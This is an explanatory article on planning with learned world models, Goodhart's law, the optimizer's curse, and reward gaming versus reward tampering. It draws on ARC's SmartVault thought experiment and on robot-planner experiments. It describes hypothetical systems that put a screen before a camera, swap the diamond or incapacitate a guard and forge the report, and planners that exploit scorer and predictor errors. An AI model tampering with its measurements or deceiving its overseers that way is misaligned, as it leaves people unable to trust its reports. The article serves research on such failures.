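# Planning with predictive world models: proxy measurements, sensor tampering and the gap between what is observed and what happens

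## How does a system choose actions by predicting what its sensors will show?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. Given recent sensor data and a sequence of possible actions, it predicts what the sensors will show next. A robot with such a model can compare thousands of possible movements before it makes one. The weakness is that the model predicts sensor readings rather than the events in the world that the robot's builders care about.

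Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Its *readings* are the frames from its camera; more generally, a reading is whatever a sensor, a test or a written report shows. The *outcome* is where the cup ends up, whether or not any sensor shows it. The system also needs a *scorer* to judge how good the readings look, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another learned model. Here it might be a program that compares the camera frame with a photograph of a cup on a shelf. Resemblance to the photograph is then a *proxy*, a quantity that designers can measure and use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly.

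### The planning loop

The world model, or *predictor*, only makes forecasts, which a separate search procedure, the *planner*, uses to choose actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a video model and its use on real robot arms, gives a clear example of the two working together.

An operator supplies a photograph of the finished state. The planner draws several hundred candidate action sequences at random, the predictor forecasts where each would lead, and the scorer measures how far each forecast is from the photograph. The planner keeps the few closest candidates and uses their average and spread to draw a new batch around that average. After ten rounds, it returns the final average as its plan. The arm carries out only the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again from there.

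Engineers call this kind of search the cross-entropy method. It is a form of sampling-based planning that draws many random candidates, keeps the best ones and draws more near them. It needs a way to score forecasts but no theory of the task, and it keeps high-scoring candidates regardless of why they score well. In model predictive control, the system plans, acts briefly and plans again. It can do this with the cross-entropy method or with other kinds of search, including ones that draw no random candidates.

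A planner searches harder when it compares more candidates and keeps fewer of them. The planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) draw 300 action sequences a round, keep the best 30 and repeat this for 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 candidates for a single plan of 25 actions. More rounds do not always help, as some of these plans worked early in the search but failed by the end. In practice, the search is limited mostly by how much computation each forecast takes. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* needed 16 seconds to choose one action using 800 samples a round. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, the same planner needed four minutes using 80 samples a round.

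Speed is one reason why many current predictors do not forecast pictures at all. They forecast a compressed internal description, called a latent state. In the notation of Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, the system starts from a history of observations and actions, h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), compresses it into a state zₜ, and learns the probability of the next state zₜ₊₁ given zₜ and the action aₜ. The planner then looks for the action sequence whose predicted final state lies nearest to the compressed goal photograph:

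a* = arg min ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖

Here ẑ(a) is the state that the predictor forecasts after the actions a, and the bars stand for distance. Compression discards information that may matter. Kim points out that a state can support accurate forecasts of future observations and still lose distinctions that affect which action is best. This can happen when two situations lead to the same sensor readings but differ in value.

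### Where such systems run

Robot arms are a simple example. *V-JEPA 2* trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in that video. The arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80%, but for that task the operators supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one.

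*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach at a much larger scale, with a predictor of 8 billion parameters and about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Its planner gets one photograph of the end state and none of the intermediate steps. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place rate is lower than the earlier 80%, but the task is harder without intermediate photographs.

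A planner does not have to generate its own candidate actions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had an existing robot controller propose eight actions at a time and used a world model only to choose among them. The success rate across 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

Other systems search in advance. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built an agent called Dreamer 4 for the video game Minecraft and trained it without letting it play. They first trained a world model on recorded play, then a reward model to predict the rewards in the recordings. Finally, they trained the agent's policy, the part that chooses an action for each situation, inside the world model's forecasts. This training strengthened the actions that led to higher predicted reward. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to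 obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Such an agent doesn't have to run a planner while it plays, but selection works the same way: a model makes forecasts, a scorer rates them, and a process favours whatever scores well. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this approach has its own difficulty, because the generated experience follows the policy as it changes, so errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual name for the resulting bias, *model exploitation*: the system settles on a behaviour because the model's errors make that behaviour look better than it is. The approach has still attracted investment. In November 2026 the start-up Embo (2026), whose team includes people who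 worked on Dreamer, announced $110 million in funding for a robot model that practises its motor skills in "diverse imagined scenarios".

### The vault

In the cup-and-shelf example, a bystander can see whether the plan worked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) devised a thought experiment in which looking is not enough to tell. ARC calls it a simplified caricature, but it isolates the difficulty better than a robot example does.

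*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. A camera films the room, and many actuators can combine in complicated ways to stop even a sophisticated thief. No human operator knows how to work them all, so the owners train a predictor. Given the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actuator commands, it forecasts the footage that would follow.

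People can follow some of the command sequences from start to finish. Many others are too complicated, so the owners judge those by their predicted videos. People rate a set of predicted videos, another model learns to reproduce the ratings, and a planner searches for the commands whose predicted video rates best. Christiano and colleagues have the system choose all its actions at once and suggest imagining that it does so by brute-force search. They note that replanning or a cleverer search would complicate the algorithm without removing the difficulty.

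A good video can have several causes. The commands may have kept the thief out, swapped the diamond for a fake, or interfered with the camera, and nobody who watches the footage could tell which. Sending a guard into the room does not solve the problem in principle, because the guard's report is another reading. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

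Christiano and colleagues say that forbidding every plan people cannot follow would avoid the risk. However, they worry that planners of this kind may turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one anyway. ARC is looking for a way to make the predictor report what is happening off camera.

### Predicted score, achieved score, true value

Three quantities make the vault's problem precise. For any plan, let

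- P be the *predicted score*, which the scorer gives to the readings that the predictor forecasts;
- R be the *achieved score*, which the same scorer gives to the readings that really arrive;
- U be the *true value*, the worth of the outcome to the designer.

All three run from 0 to 1 here, and where chance plays a part each is an average over the ways events could go. The planner chooses the plan with the highest P. The designer wants the plan with the highest U. Subtracting R and adding it back splits the difference between them:

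**P − U = (P − R) + (R − U)**

The first bracket is prediction error, which arises when the readings differ from the forecast. The second is the gap between readings and outcome, which arises when the score given to the actual readings misstates what the outcome is worth. The identity is only arithmetic and holds for any plan. It is useful because the two brackets have different causes and need different fixes.

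Suppose the vault's planner has narrowed its options to three plans, with numbers invented for illustration. The first is an ordinary lock-down that shuts the doors. The second is an odd sequence of actuator commands whose outcome the predictor gets wrong. The third puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and does nothing to protect the diamond.

| Plan | P | R | U | P − R | R − U |
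|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock-down | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd actuator sequence | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Screen before the camera | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.94 |

The planner picks the screen because it has the highest number in the P column, 0.99. The designer would have picked the lock-down, and the planner's choice gives the designer 0.90 less true value than the lock-down would have.

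If the vault had a perfect predictor, P would equal R for every plan. The odd sequence's predicted score would fall from 0.98 to 0.40, and it would no longer look like a good plan. The screen would still score highest, because the system was already right to predict that the camera would show a diamond. Better prediction therefore removes the first bracket but doesn't change the second.

The errors in the two brackets also differ in how easy they are to detect. The owners can see that something went wrong with the odd sequence by comparing the footage with the forecast after it runs. Once the screen is up, however, the footage matches the forecast exactly, so the same comparison would lead them to count the plan as a success.

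Overestimates do not always matter, though. Write g for a plan's total gap, P − U. If the planner chooses plan c when plan b was truly best, then P for c is at least as high as P for b, and it follows that

U(b) − U(c) ≤ g(c) − g(b)

In the vault example, the loss is 0.90 and the limit on the right is 0.94. If every plan looked 0.3 better than it was, the two gaps would cancel and the planner would choose as well as a perfect one. Gaps cause harm when they differ between plans, because a search for high P favours plans with a large gap as well as plans with a high value.

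An experiment by Alrasheed and colleagues shows that a planner can fail because its proxy is a poor guide, even when its forecasts are exact and no sensor has been tampered with. They replaced the learned predictor with the simulator in which the robot was acting, which made every forecast exact. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each candidate by how near the robot's gripper and the objects came to a target. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in 41% when the target was twenty steps away, about the same as the 40% it achieved at that distance with the learned predictor. Progress sometimes requires a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, and a detour lowers a score based on nearness.

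### Tampering and gaming

The second bracket therefore covers both plans that do well on a badly chosen score and plans that interfere with the measurement. Researchers first drew this distinction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a number called the reward, which corresponds to the score here. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses *reward gaming* for exploiting a mistake in the reward function and *reward tampering* for interfering with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also excludes gaming from its definition of tampering. It divides tampering into altering the reward function, as rewriting the vault's scoring program would, and altering the information that reaches the function, as the screen does.

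For a planner that works from sensor forecasts, *tampering* means changing the relation between outcome and reading so that the reading looks good whatever happens. *Gaming* means exploiting a score that rewards the wrong thing while leaving that relation alone. A plan that welds the vault shut for good would be gaming, because the camera would accurately show a diamond on its pedestal and the plan would score well, but the owner could never get the diamond out.

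A useful test is to ask what the camera would show if the diamond were gone. With the door welded shut, it would show an empty pedestal, but with the screen in place, it would still show a diamond.

The distinction affects which repairs can work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats gaming as solvable in principle with a better reward model, even if this is difficult in practice. Here, a scorer that also checked whether the door still opens would catch the welding. But if the screen and the lock-down produce the same footage, a scorer that has only the footage can't tell them apart.

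Some real cases are hard to classify as gaming or tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with exploitable glitches or omissions, and describes the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and environment together define the task. The fake diamond in the vault example is also hard to place. The camera works properly and shows exactly what is on the pedestal, which suggests gaming. But with the fake in place, the footage would look the same wherever the real diamond had gone, so by the test above this is tampering, even though nobody has touched the camera.

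## Why do proxy measures part from the goals they stand for?

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. The economist Charles Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper that first appeared in 1975. He also remarked in the paper that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it as a means of control, which became known as Goodhart's law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

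Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first, independently of Goodhart. Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. The best-known wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

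The vault's owners rely on a regularity of this kind. Whenever the footage they have seen showed a diamond, there was a diamond in the room. But they came to expect this when nobody was searching thousands of plans for the one whose footage looked best.

### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so a search for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise it. The model that rates the vault's predicted videos will rate some a little too high and others a little too low. The top-rated plan among thousands is probably good, but its rating is probably too high. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

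*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In ordinary footage of the vault, less movement means a safer diamond, because most of the movement comes from intruders. The stillest footage might come from a plan that also locks out the guards and the repair crew, which makes the diamond less safe. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so the link between measured wind and damage changes at the highest readings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

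In *causal* Goodhart, an action changes the connection between the goal and the measure. The camera shows a diamond because light travels from the pedestal to the lens. A plan can tamper with the measurement by putting a screen in front of the camera, which blocks that path, or by running a program that overwrites the video file, which bypasses it, much as a teacher might change pupils' marks. This can happen even when the owners correctly understand how the camera works.

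*Adversarial* Goodhart involves somebody else with different goals. A thief who knows that the owners judge plans by footage will look for a way to steal that leaves the footage unchanged. Incentives can also separate a proxy from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. If the vault's owners paid the guards for every night without an alarm, the guards might start switching the alarm off.

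### The optimizer's curse

Regressional error is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. Each has a true value U drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Here 0 is the worth of an average plan, and values can go below 0 or above 1.) The scorer reports

S = U + X

where X is an independent error with the same distribution as U. The score S then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score is 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.58.

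To find how much of that score is real, we need the average true value of plans with a given score s. For normal variables with an average of 0, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives

E[U | S = s] = s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X)) = s / 2

The winning plan is therefore worth about 2.29 on average, and the other 2.29 is error. The same calculation works for other numbers of plans:

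| Plans compared | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

More search makes the chosen plan fall further short of its score, but it also leads to better plans. If every proxy failed in this way, a designer would have to discount the scores but would have no reason to search less.

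Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They proved that it needs no bias in the estimates, only a habit of choosing the highest one. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, is short. Let c be the plan with the top score and b the plan that is truly best. Then S(c) is at least S(b), and U(c) is at most U(b), so

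S(c) − U(c) ≥ S(b) − U(b)

The right-hand side averages 0 because the scorer is unbiased and its errors don't affect which plan is truly best. The left-hand side, the disappointment, must therefore average at least 0.

Even with only three equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, if three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54.

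Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. In the example with 1,000 plans, this means halving every score. The planner then has a realistic estimate of what it will get, but the ranking and the chosen plan stay the same. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because it pulls the noisier ones further towards the average. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat because it can be corrected in this way. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

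### Heavy tails

The even split between value and error depends on the bell curve, where extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that the scorer is exact for most plans, but one plan in a hundred triggers a glitch that adds anything from a few hundred to many thousands of points. Among 1,000 plans, about ten trigger a glitch, and the plan with the largest glitch gets the highest score. True values differ by only a few points, so they have almost no effect on which plan is chosen. The chosen plan is worth about 0 on average, the same as a random plan, and a longer search only finds larger glitches.

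Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error X is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than this, and independent of the true value U, whose own tail is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the required score t rises,

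E[U | S ≥ t] → E[U]

When a proxy is the sum of a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error, the benefit of selecting for high proxy scores shrinks to zero as the selection threshold rises, because a very high score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the error's tail is instead thinner than every exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

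A common safeguard in training language models is a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A model can get an enormous score on very rare occasions, which raises its average score a great deal and adds almost nothing to the penalty. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the learned scorers used in such training, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed.

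Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that rates very good and very bad plans exactly but makes normal errors, with a variance of 4, on plans within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then nearly always belong to middling plans with lucky errors, and expected true value levels off however strict the selection becomes. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because strict selection favours the upper edge of the middling range.)

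### From useless to harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. When errors are independent of value, though, choosing plans that score above a threshold never does worse on average than choosing at random. It does worse only if plans with high scores tend to have low value.

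Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then selected or trained a language model's answers to score well on a smaller one. The large model's score for these answers rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For the method that generates n answers and keeps the best, the large model's score followed the curve

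R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Regressional error alone can't produce a decline, as the table above illustrates. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal error. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. Kwa and colleagues also suspect a dependence between error and value, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

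Researchers have since tried several remedies for language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) lists ensembles of reward models, averaging the weights of several reward models, and constraints on training, all of which lessen the decline. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem, according to the title of one paper on them.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

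A designer might hope to choose a proxy that can never lead the system astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

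In other words, an improvement by one standard can be a step backwards by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy ignores the kitchen, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

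The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 90% and never cleans the kitchen, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives them values of 0.9 and 0, but their true values are 0.9 and 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include every small variation on some policy, as the set of all randomised policies does, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value.

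The theorem proves only that a misleading pair of policies exists. It does not show whether a search will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value. They point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

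The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of plans. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that how often the policies visit each situation must differ in more than one direction, a condition the proof had used without stating. But the result is little help to a designer, who would need to know the true reward to find such a proxy.

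*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. An experimenter can check this by running both policies.

### Goodhart in the planner

Bakshi and Bose made that comparison for robot planners. Their planner runs every candidate plan in the same simulator the robot acts in, so errors in predicted dynamics cannot explain the results.

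The planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 plans, each a variation on the cloned policy's next 20 actions, and scores them. It then averages the plans with weights proportional to exp(score/λ) and carries out the first action of the average. The temperature λ sets the strength of the search. Many plans influence the result at the gentle setting, λ = 3, while the top-scoring plan has nearly all the weight at the hard setting, λ = 0.01.

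The scorer is a small neural network that learns from pairs of clips in which the better one is marked. For each of two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 crowd-sourced labels, which agreed with the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, they generated labels with an artificial teacher that was right on 86–88% of pairs. They also labelled some drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true scores. When they expressed a preference on a drawer pair, it matched the true ranking about 98% of the time.

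The table gives the average true return, the total true reward over an episode. The "perfect scorer" is the true reward itself.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 artificial | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
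| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 artificial | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

In every row, hard search with a learned scorer did worse than the cloned policy it started from. The largest loss was 76%, on the drawer task with human labels, where hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs and the cloned policy opened it in all 10. The results with a perfect scorer show that hard search is not harmful in itself, except on Hopper, where the robot often fell over after the 20 steps that the planner looked ahead.

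Search did help in some cases. On the window task, hard search with a learned scorer raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. On HalfCheetah, gentle search beat the cloned policy. On the drawer task, hard search reached 948 with 2,000 artificial labels instead of 500, but the same increase was not enough on the plate task, where hard search scored 319. On a button-pressing task, search made no clear difference.

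The usual test of a scorer, its accuracy on labelled pairs kept out of training, did not reveal the problem. The scorers were right 75–97% of the time, and the one trained on human drawer labels was the most accurate, even though it led to the worst failure. Bakshi and Bose traced that failure to the 55 pairs out of 300 that the labeller had marked "can't tell". Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they left out the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest correctly. A planner that compares 256 variations on one plan constantly has to choose between close options, and the labels did not cover those choices.

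Recordings of the robot suggest two kinds of failure. With artificial labels, the arm moved into a corner that the training data did not cover and the scorer rated highly, which Bakshi and Bose read as extremal Goodhart. With human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Here the scorer's estimate of the whole episode fell as the robot searched harder, which they read as the optimizer's curse recurring each time the robot replanned. They present both as interpretations, not proven mechanisms.

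Training the scorer on camera images of the drawer did not solve the problem either. The scorer was right on 87% of held-out pairs, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. All these experiments used simulated robots and small networks, most settings had 10 runs, and the human labels came from two people.

### How much search a scorer can support

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on how far a scorer can mislead a planner at a given moment. It depends on two quantities. The *error spread* σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the plans under comparison. An error that raises every score equally doesn't count. The *distance moved* s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. It is 0 when all the plans have equal weight, and √(N/k − 1) when the planner divides the weight equally among the best k of N plans. The limit is

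|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ × s

where both gains are relative to giving every plan equal weight.

Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. The top-scoring plan is about 2.8 above average, but s is about 16, so that figure could be off by as much as 8, and the planner could lose as much as 5.2 by choosing it. If the planner instead divides the weight among the 64 top-scoring plans, the predicted gain is only 1.27, but s falls to 1.73 and the error is at most 0.87, so a gain of at least about 0.4 is guaranteed. Comparing more plans makes the guarantee for the top-scoring plan worse, since s grows with √N while the top score rises much more slowly.

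This limit gives a rule for when to stop. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, the differences between scores could be entirely error, and the planner should not search. Otherwise, it should lower the temperature only until λ × s equals σ. The rule uses weights that rise linearly with the score above a cut-off, rather than exponentially, because linear weights give the best guaranteed result.

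When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true error spread, the rule did at least as well as equal weighting in all 2,042 situations they tested. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its worst loss in each setting was between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of plan value. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to meet such a situation.

In practice, nobody knows the error spread. Disagreement among five scorers trained on the same labels underestimated it by up to a factor of 2.8, because the scorers made many of the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose therefore estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and checking how often the scorer agreed. With rankings based on the true reward, the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. The rule was too cautious on the window task, where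 searching harder would have helped.

With a real robot, a person would have to rank the pairs. When one author ranked them for a scorer trained on their own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the robot barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

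## What happens when a planner searches a model that is wrong in places?

Bakshi and Bose gave their planner an exact simulator, so only the scorer could be wrong. Most planners must use a learned predictor, which may be accurate in familiar situations and very inaccurate in others. Its mistakes produce the prediction error P − R, the first bracket of the identity.

### Why a search finds the errors

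A plan's *optimism*, e, is P − R. As with the optimizer's curse, a search for high P favours plans with a large e. Predictors also often make similar errors on similar plans, so a planner that finds one overrated plan and draws new candidates near it can find others that are even more overrated.

Some planners don't draw candidates at random but follow the gradient, the direction of change that raises the predicted score fastest. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split that direction into two parts. In terms of scores, their equation is

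∇P = ∇R + ∇e

Each step of the search moves partly towards plans with better results and partly towards plans whose results the model overestimates more. The second part can be larger than the first even where the model's error e is small, because a small error can still change steeply from one plan to the next.

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" came into use after work in 2018 and 2019, although researchers had described the problem since the 1990s. The 2018 work was *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a system to play a scenario from the video game Doom. The player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a predictor on them, and then trained a small controller using only the predictor's forecasts.

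In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks worked only in the forecasts. To make them less reliable, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the forecasts, using a setting called the temperature:

| Temperature | Average score in the forecasts | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
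| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were no better than chance. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model's forecasts never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored well there, so that result reflects a bad model more than a clever exploit. With more randomness, the controller had to learn to dodge, but at 1.30 the forecast game was so hard that the controller learned less.

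### More search, worse plans

To measure what happens to a plan as the search continues, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round of the search, always from the same starting point. Most benchmarks report only whether a robot succeeds in the end, often after replanning. Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the predictor forecasts that it will reach the goal but it fails. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat.

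In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Plans found by the cross-entropy method with a published predictor, DINO-WM, solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the same rounds, the distance between the forecast's end point and the goal kept falling.

The drop from 56% to 39% understates the losses, because the search solved some problems while it lost others. Of the 122 problems solved in at least one round, the final plan failed on 64, or 52%. Some losses like these would be unsurprising with 30 attempts at each problem, but in all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the search had replaced a working plan with a failing one that had a lower predicted cost.

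They repeated the test on 13 combinations of predictor, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%.

On Wall, the cause was a mistake in the training data. The camera frames showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The predictor learned both rates and predicted only half the change in position that an action causes, so the search chose actions that were too large. The usual accuracy check on held-out data looked normal. Training the predictor further on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

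Without such a correction, it is hard to tell which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on a scale where 1 means perfectly separating failing plans from working ones and 0.5 means guessing. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A standard test for unfamiliar inputs, the distance from the forecast's end to the nearest training example, scored 0.47 and 0.46. No score based on the forecast exceeded 0.63. The search had selected forecasts that ended at the goal, so the forecasts of failing plans looked as normal as those of working plans.

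Oversized actions were a slightly better clue on Wall, but they also scored only 0.63. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52%. On Cube it lowered success from 64% to 61%, because most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the predictor got wrong.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with a gradient planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They reset the simulator to 720 saved situations and measured how far the robot actually ended up from its current subgoal. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 gradient steps, but was still 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, so most of the search was wasted but did little harm. Meanwhile, the predicted error kept falling, and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

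The same predictor was still useful for comparing action sequences taken from recorded data. When it ranked eight of these, the correlation with their real results was 0.41. For eight plans produced by gradient search, the correlation was −0.03, and the predictor picked the best plan 12% of the time, about as often as chance. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since eight optimised plans could be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Even so, a predictor's accuracy on recorded behaviour is a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans a search will find.

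### The round-trip check

A plan, unlike an adversarial image, comes with the actions that are supposed to produce its forecast, and Tian and colleagues' remedy uses these actions to check the forecast. They trained a small second network to infer from two successive states what the agent did between them. During planning, this network infers the actions from the forecast, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the actions in the plan.

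The predictors in these experiments forecast one state for every block of five actions. Two states cannot reveal all five actions, because many sequences lead from one to the other. A step left followed by a step right, for example, may end in the same place as standing still. The check therefore compares only the sum of each block. For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

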